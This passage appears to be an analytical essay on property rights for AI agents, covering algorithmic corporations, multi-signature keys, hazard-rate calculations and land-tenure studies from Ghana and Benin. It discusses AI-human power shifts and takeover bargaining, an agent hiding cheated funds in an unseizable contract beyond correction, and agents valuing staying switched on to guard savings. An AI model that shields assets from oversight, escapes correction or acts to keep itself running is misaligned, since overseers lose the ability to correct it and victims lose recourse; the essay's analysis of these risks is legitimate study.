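A promise from ten people suits a single payment, but an agent that buys and sells every day needs a more permanent arrangement. Legal rights also require a way to identify the agent that holds them. If an agent makes seventeen copies of itself for a job and deletes most of them afterwards, it is unclear which one owns the fee. A court would have to decide, but if the fee is controlled by a private key, any copy that has the key can spend the money without a decision about who owns it.

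In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would own the property however many copies of an AI work for it. An A-corp could make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership. A sale of the company would take effect only once publicly recorded.

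Every act of an A-corp needs a digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other AIs. One copy of the programming agent could have permission to buy computing time and another to send invoices, but neither could empty the account. If someone acts without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. Someone who stole the certificate could still cause trouble, but a court could probably order the return of the property.

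Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals. A manager that gives power to an AI with different goals risks losing the company's money and computing power, and badly run A-corps will eventually go broke. They want this stability because a fine deters an AI only if it affects something that AI cares about.

The design is mainly meant to hold agents and their owners accountable. It protects the assets well against a rival or a customer who doesn't pay, but much less against the owners. As in an ordinary company, they could presumably replace the manager, or close the company and keep what is left. Ohio's pending ban on AI managers would also be an obstacle there.

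| Arrangement | Whom the agent must trust | If that party breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for the agent | Legislators and courts | The agent can sue people who rob it, but it can't stop a change in the law |
| Human promises | The people it chose, and the courts that enforce their contracts | They can sue a company that won't pay, but if one of them keeps the money, the agent loses that share |
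| A-corp | The human owners | The owners can probably take the assets legally |
| Key and a fixed contract | The host, the developer, any token issuer and the blockchain's operators | The tokens may be gone within minutes, and the agent can't sue |

An agent could combine these arrangements to cover different risks. Suppose ten people each hold a share of a key, and seven must sign. A dishonest person could no longer take a tenth of the money alone, and the group could still pay if three people died or changed their minds. But if four refused to sign, the money would stay where it was, and the agent still could not sue them.

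### When one side is much stronger

All these arrangements become less reliable when one side no longer needs the other. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

By the same arithmetic, if one side has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 4 per cent of the resources to it and 76 per cent to the stronger side. Peace is still better for both, but the weaker side may end up with little more than 4 per cent. AI agents are the weaker side today, though humans could be later.

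A shift in relative strength is even more dangerous. Suppose humans would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now, but AIs will have that advantage in ten years. Fighting now gives humans 72 per cent of the total on average. If they wait, the AIs can insist on at least 72 per cent, leaving humans no more than 28. Humans who foresee this will fight now unless peace makes the total at least 2.6 times as large. Salib and Goldstein rely on trade to produce that growth, but both sides would have to believe in it before it happened.

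*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds that an AI might not take everything from people even if it were far stronger than humanity and cared only about acquiring wealth. It considers three cases, each worse for humans than the one before. If people can move to the territory of a rival AI, competition limits how much each AI can take. If one AI controls everyone, it benefits from keeping people productive. If it has no long-term interest in them, people may still be able to bargain by withholding future work.

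The second case resembles the economist Mancur Olson's comparison of bandits who raid a village once with a bandit who settles there and rules it. If the villagers produce 100 a year and the ruler takes half, his income of 50 a year is worth about 1,000 today at 5 per cent interest. Taking one entire harvest brings in only 100 and may leave nobody able to plant the next one. The village survives under the settled ruler, but its property is secure only up to the amount he finds useful to leave.

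An AI agent whose developer is the stronger side has less bargaining power than the villagers. It can refuse to work, but the developer may be able to retrain it or restart it from a copy saved before it refused. A strong developer therefore has little need to leave it any savings.

Assadi points out that even conquerors have rarely taken everything, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule. But he also notes that the American government removed the Cherokees to Oklahoma despite its treaties with them. He thinks this harmed other Americans too, because other tribes became less willing to trust their offers, but that harm didn't save the Cherokees' land. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly faced a separate and much more powerful society of AIs, and safer if AIs of many kinds had gradually joined human organisations.

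### Whether an agent's property should be beyond reach

An agent might therefore try to put its savings where no human could ever take them. Suppose it succeeds, using a contract that has no upgrade key and releases 2 per cent of the original sum a day. It then cheats a customer out of 10,000 tokens and deposits them there.

The customer can sue the company behind the agent, but that company may have dissolved or have no money. The tokens are visible on the blockchain, but no court can order their return because nobody has the power to send them back. Even if the agent tried to return the money, it would need fifty days to do so. After the theft from Binance in October 2026, by contrast, stablecoin issuers and Arbitrum's council could stop part of the money because they still had power over it.

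In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025), Marino and Juels warn that victims may have nobody to hold responsible and no way to recover stolen funds, and that people may find it harder to correct an agent that behaves badly. Freezing an account is one of the milder ways to limit harm while people find out what went wrong. If people can't freeze the account, they may turn to harsher measures sooner.

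Salib and Goldstein accept that property rights could also make AI more dangerous if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared humans or needed to trade with them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose its property for improving its own abilities without human oversight, or for buying weapons or political influence. It would have to disclose how it used its computing power, and it would not have a general right to privacy. These duties and limits do not work if the AI's savings are anonymous or nobody can seize them.

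The argument for secure property is that agents have less reason to steal, deceive or fight if they can keep what they earn. An agent that expects its developer to take its savings next week gains little by behaving well this week. This is a reasonable argument for protecting honest agents from arbitrary seizure. But the fear of losing property also encourages good behaviour, so the argument doesn't justify protecting agents from everyone in all circumstances. If an agent would keep its savings whatever it did to humans, it would have less to lose by attacking them. Assadi's argument has the same limit, since an agent whose wealth didn't depend on the legal system would have less reason to preserve that system.

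Human owners are somewhere in between. A neighbour can't legally take a person's house, but a court can order its sale to pay a debt, after a hearing where the owner can object. A savings contract could imitate this by requiring several independent bodies in different countries to agree before it paid a victim, limiting the payment to the proven loss, and giving the agent time to answer the claim.

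Such a contract would protect the agent from a greedy developer acting alone and let a robbed customer recover something. But the people on those bodies could make mistakes, take bribes or follow a government's orders. The agent would also need someone to present its side, and the obvious candidates are its developer and its principal, who may want the money themselves.

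## What the remaining risk does to long-term investment

Every arrangement so far leaves an AI agent some chance each year of losing its savings to a thief, a court, a vote or its own developer. A 3 per cent annual chance hardly matters to an agent that will spend the money next month, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether to put 30 tokens into a project that pays 100 tokens in thirty years.

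### Patience and the hazard rate

The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability that an owner who still has an asset at the start of a year loses it during that year. The discount rate, *r*, measures ordinary impatience. At 2 per cent, an owner finds 102 tokens for certain next year as good as 100 now. A payoff *V* due in *T* years is then worth today

*V* × [(1 − *h*) / (1 + *r*)]ᵀ.

With *r* at 2 per cent, 100 tokens due in thirty years come out as follows.

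| Hazard rate | Chance of still having the asset after 30 years | Value today of 100 tokens | Discount rate of a safe owner who would value it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 47 | 2.5% |
| 3% | 40% | 22 | 5.2% |
| 10% | 4% | 2 | 13.3% |

The agent should accept the 30-token project at a hazard of 0.5 per cent and refuse it at 3 per cent. The last column, (*r* + *h*) / (1 − *h*), shows that a patient owner with insecure property behaves like an impatient one. So if an agent spends its earnings at once, its developer can't tell from this whether the agent is short-sighted or expects someone to take the money.

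The table assumes that the agent will still be running to collect the payoff. If the payoff is useful only to a running agent, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that its host switches it off for good, the 22 tokens are worth about 5.

Nobody knows the true hazard rate, so an agent should average the payoff's value across the possible rates, rather than average the rates themselves. Suppose the agent thinks 0.5 per cent and 10 per cent a year are equally likely. At the average rate, 5.25 per cent, the payoff would be worth 11 tokens, but the average of its values at the two rates is 25. Savings are unlikely to last thirty years at the higher rate, so most of the distant payoff's value comes from the chance that the lower rate is the true one. If the savings last ten years, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50 to 73 per cent. But ten years without a loss are weak evidence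 about a threat that didn't exist during them, such as next year's AI models.

### Adding up the layers

Suppose an agent's key, its savings contract, the blockchain's operators and the issuer of its stablecoin each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and any one failure would wipe out the agent's savings. The probability that the savings survive a year is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1 per cent, so the combined risk is about 3.9 per cent a year. 100 tokens due in thirty years are worth about 17 today.

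Perfecting one layer has only a limited effect. If the agent eliminated the risk to its key, the 17 tokens would become 22. To reduce the total risk to 0.5 per cent, it would have to cut each of the four risks to about one in 800.

Real layers are not independent, because the same event can break several of them. One government can give orders to both an issuer and a host. A new AI model might find the fault in the contract and also write the message that tricks the agent into signing. When the agent needs every layer to hold, this overlap lowers the total hazard. It would be 4 per cent if no two of the four layers ever failed in the same year, but only 1 per cent if all four always failed together.

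Backups provide less protection when a single fault can defeat them all. Suppose a key is split into three shares, any two of which can sign. Each share has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and the owner replaces all the shares every January. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares in a year is about 0.03 per cent. If the machines holding the shares all run the same software and one fault exposes them all, the chance is 1 per cent, more than thirty times as high. Multiplying the small probabilities together gives a reliable estimate only if the backups fail independently.

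### Why theft totals don't give a hazard rate

Dividing the industry's losses by the value of its tokens gives a low hazard rate, but that figure may be misleading. Thefts in 2026 came to about 9 billion dollars, and all bitcoins together were worth roughly 1.1 trillion in early December, which gives a rate of 0.8 per cent. Counting other tokens in the total would lower it further.

Most of that figure comes from a single evening's theft from Binance, though. Without it, the same division gives about 0.2 per cent. Because Binance repaid its customers, even the larger figure is a poor measure of what a typical holder lost. It also averages coins in bank-grade vaults with coins in contracts that nobody has looked at for years.

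The totals also leave out much of an agent's risk, including frozen funds, balances that operators seize, and money that the agent's own principal collects. The last may well be the largest risk for an agent, and it will never appear in crime statistics.

To estimate a usable rate of loss, researchers would have to follow a group of similar holdings for years and count how many their owners lost. Lists of past attacks include only the losses, not the number of similar contracts that nobody robbed. The histories are also short. If twenty comparable savings contracts had each run for five years without a loss, the true hazard could still be 3 per cent a year, since that rate would produce the same record about one time in twenty. The thirty-year payoff is worth less than half as much at 3 per cent as at 0.5 per cent, and nobody yet has the data to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

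### Spreading savings over several ledgers

An agent that can't lower the hazard can still divide its savings. Suppose it splits 100 tokens equally over four blockchains, each with an independent hazard of 3 per cent a year. Its expected loss in the first year is 3 tokens, the same as on one blockchain. But splitting the tokens reduces its chance of losing everything within thirty years from 60 per cent to 13 per cent.

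The drawback is that some loss becomes almost certain. The chance of keeping all 100 tokens for thirty years falls from 40 per cent to less than 3. This is a good tradeoff for an agent that needs only 25 tokens to pay someone to restart it, but a bad one for an agent that needs all 100 to buy its own machine.

The agent could do better by dividing what is left equally among the four blockchains again after each loss. It would then lose everything only if all four failed in the same year. But the average loss would still be 3 per cent a year, and each move might require a bridge between blockchains, which has its own risks.

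The risks of holding assets on four blockchains may also not be independent. USDC on all four networks depends on one issuer, and a single key may control all four addresses. Using a separate key for each address fixes the second problem but gives the agent four keys to guard, and if it guards each one less carefully, the expected loss goes up.

### Assets that can't run away

Expropriation risk works much like a tax on effort, as Besley and Ghatak (2010), in *Property Rights and Economic Development*, show with a simple model of a farmer. Translated to an agent, suppose it spends *e* tokens of computing time on research that yields a result worth 20√*e* on average, and that somebody takes the result with probability *τ*. The agent chooses *e* to maximise

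(1 − *τ*) × 20√*e* − *e*,

and the best choice is 100 × (1 − *τ*)². With no risk it spends 100 tokens and produces 200. With a 30 per cent risk it spends 49 and produces 140. The agent's expected profit falls from 100 to 49, so a risk of less than a third costs it half its gain.

This result depends on the farmer, or the agent, committing effort before knowing whether anyone will take the product away. An owner who can see the threat in time to leave with the asset faces less risk, by an amount that depends on the asset.

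Suppose a threat arrives in one year out of ten. It always costs the owner of a factory the factory, but the owner of some ether notices in time in eight cases out of ten and moves the coins elsewhere. The hazard is 10 per cent for the factory and 2 per cent for the ether. At the same 2 per cent discount rate, the factory would have to pay about thirteen times as much in thirty years to be worth the same today. Land has the same weakness, and so does a research project that is useless until it is finished. (A finished result is only a file, which the agent can send to another host in seconds, but the thief keeps a copy.)

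Insecurity affects how an agent uses its money as well as how much it saves. The agent will prefer coins to buildings and quick jobs to long projects, even where the long project would be worth far more to everyone. This effect is harder to judge when a contract releases only 2 per cent of the agent's coins a day, because the limit protects them from a thief by making them harder to move, and so more like land.

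Besley and Ghatak also count the effort owners put into defence, which they call "guard labor". For an agent, this would mean repeatedly scanning its contract, keeping spare copies and changing its keys. In their model, an owner with spare time guards more as the risk rises from a low level, but may guard less when the risk is high, because it then produces so little that there isn't much to defend. When time is short, every hour of guarding takes an hour away from production. But if guarding cuts the hazard from 3 to 0.5 per cent, it adds about 25 tokens to the present value of the thirty-year payoff, so the agent could sensibly spend up to that much on it today.

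### Fallow land in Ghana

Economists have tested whether people invest less when they might lose the asset, and several of the best-known studies come from farms in Ghana. Besley (1995), using evidence from two regions, gave three reasons why firmer rights might encourage investment. Farmers can expect to keep what they improve, they can borrow against the land, and they can sell or rent it to someone who will pay for the improvement. He also examined whether farmers improve land to strengthen their claim to it, in which case secure rights would be a result of investment as well as a cause of it.

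Goldstein and Udry (2008) could measure the danger directly in *The Profits of Power*. They followed couples in four clusters of villages in Akwapim, in southern Ghana, and interviewed each husband and wife fifteen times over two years. The main crops there are maize and cassava, and the main investment is leaving a plot fallow so that the soil recovers. Soil scientists recommend leaving it fallow for six to eight years, but the median in the sample was four.

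Farmers in Akwapim almost never lose a plot while crops are growing on it, but they can lose it while it lies fallow. Most of the land ultimately belongs to a chief, and the leaders of each extended family on the mother's side allocate it among members according to need and influence. About 18 per cent of the farmers sampled held some local office, such as head of a lineage. They left their plots fallow for almost two years longer than others in the same household.

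To test whether wealth or farming skill explained office-holders' longer fallows, Goldstein and Udry compared plots that belonged to the same person. Office-holders left land from their own lineage fallow for over two years longer than their other plots. Their influence had the most effect on land where influence decided who kept it. Wealth made no measurable difference.

Goldstein and Udry used the length of time farmers had held their plots to estimate the yearly risk of losing fallow land. It was about 20 per cent for male office-holders on their own lineage's land and over 40 per cent for women who held no office on other land. Their model values future harvests with the formula above. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a harvest worth 100 after six years of fallow is worth 56 today if the land is safe, 15 if the yearly risk of losing it is 20 per cent, and less than 3 if the risk is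 40 per cent.

Once Goldstein and Udry accounted for the hazard, they could explain the short fallows with discount rates of roughly 10 to 30 per cent, rather than by assuming the farmers were extremely impatient. Each extra year of fallow added about 550,000 cedis of profit per hectare, nearly as much as the average profit of around 600,000. By Goldstein and Udry's admittedly speculative estimate, the short fallows cost Ghana just under 1 per cent of its output in 1997.

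Other research is less clear. Fenske (2011) reviewed the work on West Africa in *Land tenure and investment incentives* and called the results "often confusing and contradictory". Studies that compare plots within a household are among those least likely to find a link between secure tenure and investment, so it is more impressive that Goldstein and Udry found one. Huntington and Shenoy (2021) point out that observational studies have a general problem because secure land usually goes to people with power and status, who also find it easier to invest for other reasons.

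A randomised trial in Benin avoids that problem. Some villages mapped their land and marked the boundaries with cornerstones. Goldstein and Houngbedji report in *Formalizing Rural Land Rights in West Africa* that farmers in those villages shifted towards long-term investment, though their yields had not yet risen. Women left more of their land fallow and moved their crops from the newly marked plots to less secure land outside the village, to guard that land. This is guard labour, and it suggests that making one asset safer can shift guarding effort to whichever asset is still exposed.

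### Protection from rulers and protection from partners

Farmers in Akwapim could lose land to the people who allocated it. A buyer who refuses to pay is a different kind of threat. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) tried to find out which threat does more harm to an economy. They separate "property rights institutions", which protect citizens from the government and powerful elites, from "contracting institutions", which help ordinary people enforce agreements with each other.

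For contracts, they used measures such as the number of formal steps needed to collect on a bounced cheque or an unpaid debt. According to the World Bank figures they cite, enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and 50 in New Zealand. For protection from rulers, they preferred a seven-point scale of how tightly a country's rules bind its executive.

Rich countries can afford better courts and better constitutions, so simply comparing countries would not show whether these institutions cause wealth or result from it. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used differences from colonial history. Former British colonies inherited a legal system with fewer formalities, which affects contracts today but has little to do with limits on the executive. Where European settlers died in large numbers, or where many people already lived, the colonisers tended to set up governments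 to extract wealth, and weak limits on rulers often persisted after colonial rule ended.

Acemoglu and Johnson compared 51 former colonies, using their colonial history to account for differences in limits on rulers. Limits that were firmer by about two points on a seven-point scale went with more than six times the income per person and considerably more investment. A simple comparison that leaves out colonial history gives less than twice the income, and they attribute the difference to crude measurement. Once they took protection from rulers into account, contract enforcement had no clear effect on income or investment, only on the size of the stock market.

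These estimates deserve some caution because the economist David Albouy has disputed the settler death rates they rely on, though the main result also holds when population density in 1500 is used instead. In *Further Unbundling Institutions*, Braunfels (2016) later split the first category in two and found a strong effect from political limits on elites, some evidence of an effect from property protection itself, and no evidence of one from contract enforcement.

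Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation, which they call a conjecture, is that people can work around bad courts but not around a government. A lender facing bad courts can charge more interest, insist on a different kind of contract or deal only with borrowers it knows. These measures don't work against a government, because it is the final judge of every contract, including any meant to restrain it.

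If it is right, code is poorly suited to supporting long-term investment, because it mainly enforces contracts. It gives an agent much less protection against the developer, the host, the token's issuer and the state, which have power over the agent like a ruler's power over subjects.

The match isn't exact, because code weakens the argument that rulers have the last word. A state has to go through other people to reach coins that an agent controls with a key, and a contract with no upgrade key doesn't need the state to enforce it. Contract enforcement may also matter more to software than to people. Lenders in countries with poor courts fall back on acquaintance and reputation, but an agent dealing with a stranger whose address is a week old can't rely on either. Escrow could allow such agents to make trades that otherwise wouldn't happen.

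### From farmers to software

Nobody has run a comparable study on AI agents, and the results from Ghana and the former colonies carry over only in part. The formula applies to any owner that cares about a future payoff, so the effect should have the same direction, but its size could be very different. Farmers in Akwapim faced hazards of 20 per cent and more, while a careful agent might face 3 per cent. The evidence about whole countries also includes effects on schools, roads and politics that don't arise for a single owner with a wallet.

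Goldstein and Udry think the Ghanaian system has lasted because it moves land to families in need, and they note that West Africa has almost no landless rural class. Farmers who lose a plot this year may receive another if they later fall into need. An agent that loses its savings to a thief or its developer has no claim on anyone afterwards, so the same hazard rate would hurt it more.

Just as a farmer's plot is most at risk when it lies idle, an agent's savings are most at risk when the agent is switched off or waiting. Long-term saving is mostly waiting, so an agent might respond as the women in Benin did, by staying active around its money even when leaving the money alone would be better.

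An AI agent also differs from a farmer in that its developer can change how much it cares about the future, or train it not to mind losing what it holds. Such an agent might keep working just as hard after a seizure, in which case none of these calculations would predict its behaviour.
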